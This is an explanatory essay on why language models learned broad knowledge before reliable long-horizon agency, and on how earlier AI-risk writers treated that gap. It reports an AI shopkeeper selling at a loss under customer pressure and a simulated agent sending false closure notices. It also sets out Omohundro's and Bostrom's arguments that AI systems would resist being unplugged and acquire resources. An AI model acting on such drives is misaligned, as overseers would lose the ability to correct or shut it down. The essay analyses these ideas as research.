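# Why language models gained broad knowledge before reliable long-horizon agency, and what that means for AI risk

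## What knowledge and long-horizon agency are, and how they came apart

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that has learned to predict text and can therefore answer questions, write and reason in words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. By 2023 the best models could explain contract law, fix a short program and do reasonably well at undergraduate chemistry, but they could not reliably finish a job that takes a competent person an afternoon. Models mostly gained that ability in 2025 and 2026, first in software, and it is still uneven in other fields.

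Writers on AI risk care about the order because knowledge and action carry different dangers. A model that can explain how attackers break into a hospital's network poses a different problem from one that can break in, stay for a week and work around the people trying to evict it. For some years, only the first kind of model existed.

A chatbot of 2023 could write a sensible page on a shop's suppliers, margins and stock control in half a minute, but in spring 2025 a newer model lost money when it ran a small shop for about a month. *Project Vend*, from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, supplied the physical labour.

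### How a text predictor becomes a shopkeeper

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, uses a very large collection of text. Suppose the collection contains the sentence "A can that costs the grocer 60 cents and sells for a dollar earns a gross profit of 40 cents." The model receives the sentence as far as "profit of" and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. If the model gave "40" a probability of 1 in 100, the penalty is about 4.6 (in natural logarithms); if it gave 9 in 10, the penalty is about 0.1. Over trillions of such corrections, the model learns facts, arithmetic, methods and manners of speech from every trade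 whose members write things down, because all of these help to lower the penalty. It learns them by predicting text, without doing tasks such as ordering stock.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the procedure shifts the model towards attempts that score well. The companies behind the early chatbots used it mainly to make replies helpful and polite, based on people's ratings. Later they added tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. A shop's bank balance could also serve as a score, but it arrives late and combines the effects of hundreds of decisions. Anthropic mentions reinforcement learning on business decisions only as a longer-term possibility.

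Even after both stages, the model only produces text. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions through tools, using the results of each to choose the next. Ordinary software around the model, called a scaffold, makes this possible by supplying tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model its goal, a list of tools and a record of events so far. The model writes a request, such as a web search for Dutch chocolate milk. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the record and calls the model again, repeating this until the job is finished or the budget runs out. Claudius could search the web, email Andon Labs to request restocking, chat with customers on Slack (the office messaging system), change prices and keep notes. It needed the notes because running a shop for a month generates more text than fits in the context window, the text a model can take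 in at one time.

What an agent can do therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model. A second account, also titled *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025), covers the months after the first trial, when newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) ran the shop with better tools, including a customer database and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic had changed both the model and the scaffold, and the staff had also begun to tire of haggling, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Anthropic rated the instructions to check prices and delivery times before quoting them as one of the most effective changes. It also installed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this did little. The second agent approved Claudius's requests for leniency towards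 customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

### Four abilities under one word

People who call a model intelligent may mean any of four abilities: knowing facts and methods, conversing, planning in words, and carrying out a plan over hours or days. Employers assume that these abilities occur together, so they test the first three in a job interview and infer the fourth.

That inference would have failed with Claudius, and the discounts are the clearest case. Staff repeatedly talked the agent into offering discount codes. Someone then pointed out that a special discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius began its reply with "You make an excellent point!" and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify prices and abolish the codes. It understood the problem, discussed it sensibly and made a reasonable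 plan, but within days it was offering discount codes again.

The agent made other, similar mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. In a chat window, the same model probably would not have advised a shopkeeper to sell at a loss.

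Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness made the model far too willing to grant requests. If so, the agent may have been able to hold a price but too accommodating to do so. The shop's sales results would look the same if the agent had lacked the ability.

Carrying out a plan differs from the other three abilities because the steps depend on each other. A bad price in a shop becomes a precedent that the next customer cites, whereas a bad answer in a chat causes harm only once, and a person usually reads it before anything happens. Long-horizon agency is the ability to pursue one goal through many dependent steps, noticing and repairing errors on the way.

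Early agents failed most dramatically when they had to repair their mistakes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending business. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well. In its shortest run, it could not get items into the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and, at message 245 of 1,076, emailed a formal notice that the business was closing. The business kept running, and the model was soon sending emails about "unauthorized fees". One good run shows that a model can do a task, but it is weak evidence that the model will do it next time.

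Lost memory causes less obvious failures, and it still did in 2026. That April, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the agent lost track of old orders once they dropped out of its context window. In San Francisco, another agent, Luna, managed a store and fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself.

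### The time horizon

The usual measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete is its time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

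Those hours are how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Claudius ran for a month, but METR put the same model's horizon at about 50 minutes.

Repetition doesn't make a task long either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. Running a shop for a month falls somewhere in between. Most days consist of jobs that take minutes, such as answering a message or reordering drinks. The month is more than a series of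 short tasks because details carry over from one job to the next, like the price promised on Monday or the gloves already in the cupboard.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, more like a skilled freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the work.

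The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the measure's limits. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a horizon measured on programming tasks shouldn't be assumed to apply to other jobs.

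### The gap in dates

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could write a passable paragraph and had a horizon of about two seconds. The gap between knowledge and horizon was clearest in GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI reported that it scored in around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but METR later measured its horizon at a few minutes, which is less time than a law firm would trust a person who had passed the bar to work alone.

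The horizon then grew fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% interval on the second figure is so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That report is based on a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes such capabilities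 as getting harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

The evidence on shops is more mixed. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) in June that the office vending business now ran so well that "I don't actually think humans can do much better." His company runs the business, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. The Stockholm café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days and that the fees for running the model often matched or exceeded the day's takings. Perhaps a human manager would have struggled there too. *AutoVend* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it compares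 agents with a baseline. Four of the five agents that managed a network of vending machines did worse than a simple rule-based program for stock control.

The newest test probably makes the agents look worse than they are. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invented and ran 15 real online businesses for 77 hours. The businesses made 12 sales in total, and each lost between $18 and $503. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first because it lost the least. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) adds that each business had $1,000 in capital and no human help. Few human founders turn a profit in their first 77 hours either.

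It is unclear whether the delay between knowledge and agency made AI safer or only postponed the danger. For several years, people had models that knew a great deal but could do little alone, and they could have used that time to study the models and build controls while mistakes still did little harm. But each gain in agency goes to a model that already has this knowledge, so an agent that arrives late may be more dangerous than an early one would have been.

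## Whether earlier writings on AI risk assumed that knowledge and agency would rise together

People who notice the delay between knowledge and agency often add that earlier writers on AI risk failed to predict it. In the comments on *AGI isn't just a technology*, an online forum essay, one reader complained that the gap "was never predicted or expected by the alignment theorists", the people who study how to make AI do what its makers intend. Another replied that events had gone "exactly as predicted". OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, and this reader said that within a few weeks someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it act on its own.

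The two readers had different predictions in mind. The older literature contains, or seems to contain, three claims about intelligence and agency, and a person can believe any of them without the others:

- Intelligence means, by definition, the ability to achieve goals.
- People will turn tools into agents, because agents are worth more.
- Knowledge and agency will appear at about the same time as AI develops.

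The delay between broad knowledge and reliable agency is evidence only against the claim that the two would arrive together. Most of the well-known texts assert the definition, and several predict that tools will become agents. One comes close to claiming that the abilities would arrive together, but none predicted that broad knowledge would come years before reliable action.

### Definitions built on action

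Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gave the definition in its best-known form: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes it among the definitions it examines.

Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a formula. An agent π acts in an environment μ and collects rewards, whose expected total is V(π, μ). The agent's universal intelligence is

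Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can play only one fairly complicated game. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded scores higher because it gets a little reward in almost every environment.

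In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, knowledge raises an agent's score only if the agent uses it. They discuss a 1921 definition of intelligence that included "knowledge possessed", ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and say that knowledge is "not by itself sufficient". Their measure does reward looking ahead. In one example, an agent at a playground slide gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and sixteen times the resting reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom. Legg and Hutter also refused to limit how far ahead a good agent should look, because any limit would be too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

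This definition makes intelligence and agency nearly the same thing, so no experiment could show that they don't rise together. It also means that a 2023 chatbot was knowledgeable but only modestly intelligent, which may be an odd way to talk.

Legg and Hutter came close to describing a system with broad knowledge but little agency. They reviewed a proposal to test machines by how well the machines compress text. A program that gives the next piece of text a probability *p* can store that piece in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is the pretraining penalty in different units. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people, using their knowledge of the world, needed about 1. Legg and Hutter accepted that a machine that compressed dialogue extremely well could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.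 But they noted the criticism that a powerful compressor might not translate easily into a general-purpose AI. They objected to another test without interaction on the grounds that an agent needs to do more than watch, however "insightful" a spectator it is.

The earlier writings on AI risk did not suggest that systems with broad knowledge but little agency would come first. If anything, they described agents without much language, which learned what to do from rewards, as a dog does, because a good command of language seemed "too strong an assumption."

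Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI-risk nonprofit Singularity Institute, also defined intelligence by results. His *Optimization* (2008) measures a mind's power by how small a target it can hit among all possible outcomes. Hitting a target that random choice would hit once in a million tries takes about 20 bits of power, since 2²⁰ is about a million. He defined intelligence as this power divided by the resources used, or "efficient optimization". He wrote that an AI that can steer the future only weakly "will not be able to much benefit or much harm humanity". By that standard, a model that knows a great deal but can do little is not yet dangerous, though the standard leaves out people who act on the model's advice. Yudkowsky did not say whether such a model would ever exist, or for how long.

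Steve Omohundro, another early writer on AI risk, called a system intelligent if it is "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world". He gave this definition in a March 2008 talk, published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), and then asked what a powerful chess-playing robot would do. It would have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could not win games without power, and a reason to take extra computers, because they would improve its play. Omohundro also expected a system that could rewrite itself to make its goals consistent by removing circular preferences. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste petrol.

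The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) attributes tendencies such as acquiring computing resources to "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". Language models up to 2023 knew a great deal and showed little sign of hoarding computers. This does not show that the prediction failed, because the argument covers only systems that already pursue a goal, and the word "sufficiently" leaves open when the tendencies would appear. A critic could fairly reply that this word also makes the claim hard to prove wrong.

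In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition combines abilities that language models acquired at different times.

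Bostrom didn't claim that knowledge and agency were inseparable, though. He noted in parentheses that an agent might be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". He also described agents with little use for knowledge. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after it fixes itself to a rock. Bostrom didn't say in what order an AI's abilities would develop.

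### Bostrom on language and tools

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reported a common view that understanding language at a human level is "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level intelligence in general. He therefore thought that whoever first built a machine with an adult's grasp of language would probably already have a machine that could match people at everything else, or would have one soon.

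This is the clearest statement in these texts that the abilities would arrive together, and it has held up badly. GPT-4 is the obvious counterexample, because in 2023 it did very well on the bar exam but very badly on long tasks. A defender can fairly answer that three years is a short time in the history of technology. A defender can also say that GPT-4 did not understand language as an adult does, but that is harder to assess because we would first have to decide what a machine that understood language could do.

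The same book sorts superintelligent systems by how much they do on their own. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, perhaps for a very long time. A tool, like most software, has no goals of its own.

Bostrom doubted that a powerful tool AI would remain a tool. The pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes his argument at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Bostrom argued that if programmers define success and leave the software to search for a solution, a good enough search will include a plan for the search itself, and that plan may work better with more computers and no interruptions. He wrote that such ideas appear when the software's cognitive abilities "reach a sufficiently high level". He concluded that it might be better to build an agent on purpose, because the programmers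 could then see more easily which criteria would determine its actions.

In this argument, agency grows out of cognitive power whether or not anyone wants it, so the two are more closely linked than in arguments about markets. The chatbots of 2020 to 2023 were not much of a test of this argument, because they produced text one piece at a time and did not search at length for plans that met a formal criterion.

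### The dispute over tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction between tools and agents into the debate in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the part in which he accused the institute of neglecting the distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one, which the driver can take or ignore.

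In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data. An agent then carries out A, while a tool only displays A, along with its likely results and the alternatives. Programmers who can separate the calculation from what follows can therefore choose to build a tool. Karnofsky thought that a tool would be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful. His forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

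Yudkowsky replied the same year that displaying a plan is complicated because the program has to choose what to tell the user, which requires a model of the user. A program that picks explanations for their effect on a person is already aiming at an outcome in the world. Users also often can't check the program's answer. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody can tell by looking how the protein will fold. Yudkowsky also denied that most software gives advice, and said that programs that make suggestions seem typical because they are the ones people see. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders without someone approving each one.

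*Tools want to become agents* describes another way for a tool to become an agent. A tool that looks for the best plan should consider everything its owner could use, including the tool itself. The tool may be the most capable thing the owner has, so the best plan may be to let the tool act.

Gwern, who first published the essay in 2016 and has revised it since, made the economic case. Suppose a trading program and the person overseeing it each account for half the time a decision takes. Speeding up the program can then at most double their combined speed. Taking the person out removes this limit. The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were deciding more and more games.

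Gwern questioned whether even Karnofsky's example, Google Maps, was just a tool. Google presumably tests versions of Maps on its users and keeps the ones that increase user traffic and advertising revenue. Maps then affects where people drive, and their journeys supply new data. Gwern suggested that a product like this is an agent whose goal nobody has written down.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns more when it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. For example, random movements of a robot arm almost never produce a successful grip, so a program that only studies recordings of them has almost no successes to learn from. A program that tries its best guess and improves on it can learn to grip. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of human Go players,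 then became superhuman by playing against itself.

Gwern added a short proof to these examples. An agent that only answers questions is a tool, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting doesn't help. It compares the best possible systems, so it gives no reason to expect people to build good agents before good tools.

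In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that studies of superintelligence had typically assumed a mind inside "a rational utility-directed agent", an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He instead pictured a growing range of AI services, each performing particular tasks, that together could do what people had expected of a single superintelligent agent. Gwern summarises Drexler as expecting narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler didn't dismiss the danger from agents, and in a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

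### How the predictions fared

In 2023, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked who had been right. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because companies were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. From 2020 to 2023, the most capable general models mostly wrote text for a person to use or discard, much as Google Maps offers a route. Companies have since trained and sold agents, so the reader's verdict looks better now than it did in 2023.

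The later explanation for this is the one Gwern gave. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the labs' interest in agents down to business sense and demand from users. (Soares's 2023 defence of the classic view concerned a different pair: competence at long tasks and goal-directed behaviour, which he regarded as nearly the same thing.)

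Karnofsky was right about how people would use the early models, but less so about how the models would work. ChatGPT writes text that its training has made likely, rather than scoring a list of possible actions and displaying the winner with its reasons. Its developers can't simply read off why it produced a given answer. People are also worse at judging the output than Karnofsky hoped. Gwern reports that the raters whose scores OpenAI used to train its models were easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers, which supports Yudkowsky's point about checking. Karnofsky also presented tools as the default form of AGI itself, whereas they dominated for a few years while the models were still some way short of AGI.

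Gwern's economic forecast has been the most accurate. It allowed for the delay, since Gwern expected people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and until about 2024 they usually were. The claim that agents would be more intelligent looked wrong at first, because the models with the broadest knowledge had acquired it by predicting a fixed collection of text, and systems that learned by trial and error knew far less. The essay now includes the remark that reinforcement learning "is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but Gwern revised the essay after GPT-3 came out, so this may be hindsight. The claim about intelligence has looked more plausible since companies began to apply reinforcement learning to models that had already learned from text. DeepMind had followed the same order with AlphaGo, which learned from human games first.

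Drexler was partly right. Many agents do look like services, in that a customer gives them a bounded job and they stop when they finish it. But he expected general ability to come from many specialised systems, whereas a single language model can explain the law, write software and manage a shop.

The complaint that nobody expected the gap is a fair criticism of the dispute as a whole. Both sides argued about whether people would or should let an AI act, and paid much less attention to whether an AI that recommends the right action could also carry out a long series of actions. In Karnofsky's scheme, an agent is a tool that has been instructed to execute its recommendations instead of displaying them, so a tool that gives good advice should become a good agent as soon as someone changes the instruction. Programmers more or less made that change when they put chatbots into scaffolds, but the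 resulting agents often did as poorly as Claudius did when it tried to stop offering discount codes.

Gwern came closest to seeing this problem. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of what to do after one. Go programs trained only on human games could have serious trouble with strategies so bad that no human in the records had tried them. Similarly, an agent that has made a bad move of its own faces a situation that expert records rarely cover.

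In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats the abilities as separate. His argument concerns systems that meet three conditions. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, meaning they "make and execute plans" in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning this model represents reasonably accurately what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith considers whether such systems will be feasible and whether anyone will have strong incentives to build them before he considers how they might behave.

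The lag is consistent with this scheme as written. A 2023 model could explain how governments and companies gain power and could draft a plan, but it could seldom carry out a long one. Carlsmith's argument therefore did not apply to it, however much it knew. He did not say which condition AI would meet first, but he warned that confusion about concepts like agency was one of the most likely ways for such an argument to mislead.

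## How training on text reversed the order in which evolution produced agency and knowledge

Language models acquired knowledge before agency because companies chose to train them on text, which records what people know much better than how they get things done. In evolution, agency came first. Animals were finding food and recovering from setbacks hundreds of millions of years before humans began to write. The gains of 2025 and 2026 suggest that machines can learn to carry out long software tasks sooner than some researchers expected. Those researchers had inferred from evolution's order that agency is the hard part of intelligence and would take machines a long time to acquire, which may still be true of coping with unfamiliar surroundings.

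### What the prediction penalty rewards

The pretraining penalty, −log *p* for each piece of text, adds up over the whole collection, so training favours anything that lowers it in many places. Learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia lowers the penalty a little in every document that needs the fact. Learning style lowers it even more, because style affects nearly every word. If a model recognises a legal contract from its first line and can raise the probability of each later piece by a tenth, this reduces the penalty by only about 0.1 per piece, but by nearly 500 over a contract of 5,000 pieces.

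A language model is too small to memorise all of its training text. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 can store about 0.07 bits per token, a piece of text about four characters long. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or about four bits per token, so the model can keep perhaps a fiftieth of the information in its training text. It keeps facts that appear in ten thousand documents, and methods such as long division that help with sums it has never seen. It mostly loses the particulars of individual lives, such as one shopkeeper's bad week.

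The penalty also counts every piece equally, regardless of its importance. Suppose a shopkeeper writes 1,500 words, or about 2,000 pieces, about a year in which the shop nearly closed. The passage on how the shopkeeper noticed that the shop was losing its profits to discounts might take up 20 pieces, or 1% of the total. A model that predicts this passage badly and the rest well gets an excellent score, even though that discovery mattered more to the shop than anything else that year.

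Most writers leave out the steps and failed attempts that led to their finished work. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, gives the example of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program that other programmers review before accepting. The public record shows which files the programmer changed, but not how they found those files, what they read before editing them, or how a failed test altered their next attempt. Even records that preserve the order of the work usually include only the version that succeeded. Training data can therefore contain millions of repairs but very few examples of someone pursuing a wrong idea at length.

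In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process and test whether restoring some of that process helps a model learn. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini guess the background knowledge and reasoning behind passages of mathematical writing, then inserted the guesses into the passages. A small model trained on the expanded text solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 5.7% after training on the raw text and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from spelling out the steps at all, and some may come from using a stronger model to make the guesses. The guesses restored missing reasoning but not false starts.

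Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA came closer to testing the effect of false starts. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), they note that pretraining data usually contains almost no records of agents at work. Models also typically read this data in stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, whereas the records of a software project can run to hundreds of thousands. The team gave two copies of a model 100 billion tokens of extra training each. One copy's training relied on what programmers leave behind, such as whole programs, histories of changes and error logs. For the other, about a tenth of the material was logs of AI agents using tools, testing changes and recovering from failures. Both copies, and a third without the extra training, then trained on the same examples of agents' work.

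On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the model without extra training fixed 59.7%. The model trained on the programmers' records fixed 60.5%, and the one also trained on the agents' logs fixed 63.5%. These differences are small, and on a noisier test of command-line work the programmers' records seemed to make the model worse. The logs also had an advantage because they resembled the examples that all three models were later trained on. Still, one would expect this result if ordinary records contain too little trial and error. Singhal and colleagues also found that how well a model predicted unseen code did not reliably indicate how good an agent it would become.

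### The order in evolution

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims straight while the sugar around it gets more concentrated. When the concentration drops, it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It knows almost nothing, yet it pursues food and recovers from wrong turns, and bacteria have probably done something similar for billions of years. Animals that steer towards food with a nervous system appeared more than 500 million years ago, and a small nervous system is enough. *Robots That Rove*, a 1985 essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec, gives slugs and worms about a thousand nerve cells, compared with a hundred billion for animals whose behaviour comes close to ours. Language arrived perhaps 100,000 years ago, though estimates vary widely. Language models start with writing, which is only a little over 5,000 years old.

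AI researchers first tried something closer to evolution's order. From about 2013, many used reinforcement learning to train programs on video games. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that he had worked there on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, and that this was "way too early". Like the robot arm in Gwern's example, an agent that presses keys at random almost never succeeds. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which already contain much information about what web pages are for. Knowledge came first partly because the other order had failed, at least with the computers and methods of the time.

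Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, compared the minds produced by evolution and by pretraining. A zebra can run after its mother within an hour of birth because evolution has already supplied most of what it needs, which it couldn't learn in that time by twitching its muscles at random. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they pretrain networks on text from the internet. Karpathy wrote that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," because it gives a network a starting point from which reinforcement learning can succeed. But a network trained to imitate documents becomes what he calls a ghost, an imperfect replica of the people who wrote them, rather than an animal. He thinks that further training may make the ghosts more like animals, or that the two may remain as different as planes and birds.

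Patel objected that evolution passes on very little knowledge. Figures in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) support this. Storing the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds around 400 megabytes. The genome can therefore specify only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. This makes evolution more like designing a network and its training procedure than like pretraining, in which the network acquires its knowledge.

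Karpathy partly agreed. He replied that pretraining both stores facts and builds general procedures for finding and continuing patterns. He suspects that the facts hinder agents, which rely on them too much and do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core". If he is right, broad knowledge hindered agency as well as helping it, but nobody has yet built such a model to test the idea.

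The instincts may matter more to agency than either man suggested. An animal stays hungry until it eats, so hunger keeps bringing it back to the search for food however often it gets distracted. Pretraining supplies no similar drive, so a scaffold has to rely on repeating the goal in the text it sends to the model.

### Moravec's paradox and its newer version

The idea that machines struggle most with abilities that evolved early goes back to the 1980s. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation (quoted in full in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*) was that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain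 a billion years of experience. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and argued that it seems difficult only because people have not had time to get good at it.

Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, thought that age alone could not explain the pattern, because basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He proposed that an ability is hard for machines to copy if it is old and if doing it better left an animal with many more descendants. He also suggested a rough way to recognise such abilities. Where selection has been strong, people hardly differ, as with walking, whereas in mathematical research the best people may be ten times as productive as their colleagues. Tasks at which people differ widely should therefore be the ones that machines master early.

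In the newer version of the paradox, knowledge and reasoning come easily to machines, but persistent agency is hard. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, came close to stating this when they talked to Patel in April 2025. Besiroglu named agency and coherence over very long periods as abilities that AI might still need. Erdil said that animals already have many of the abilities of a good worker, including the pursuit of long-term goals, and that adding what animals can do to existing AI might be enough for AGI. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast with Erdil, also lists agency and common sense as practical skills that remain hard, under the heading "Moravec's Paradox today". Both men also thought that AI lacked suitable training data, so they didn't attribute the whole lag to evolution.

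Patel drew the opposite conclusion from the same paradox, that AI should quickly learn to make long-term plans and carry them out. He argued that this ability is recent because it separates people from other animals, which can't book a flight either. When Erdil brought up animals' long-term goals, Patel answered that evolution had supplied them. A lion can stalk a gazelle, but he didn't expect it to do well if put in the Sahara and told to find lizards. Erdil doubted that a person with no relevant experience would do much better.

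### Old persistence and new planning

Erdil and Patel had different abilities in mind. Persistence, meaning sticking to a goal and trying something else when a step fails, is ancient. Deliberate planning over many days, in which someone pictures a future state and works back from it, looks much more recent. A squirrel that buries nuts may be following an instinct without any idea of winter. Even in people, much of this kind of planning may come from culture. *Social agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people today seem so goal-directed because, over thousands or tens of thousands of years, people copied the habits of those who succeeded. That may overstate the role of culture, since hunter-gatherers had to decide where to spend the next season and raise children over many years. Natural selection therefore probably favoured some long-range planning well before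 farming, though nobody knows how strongly.

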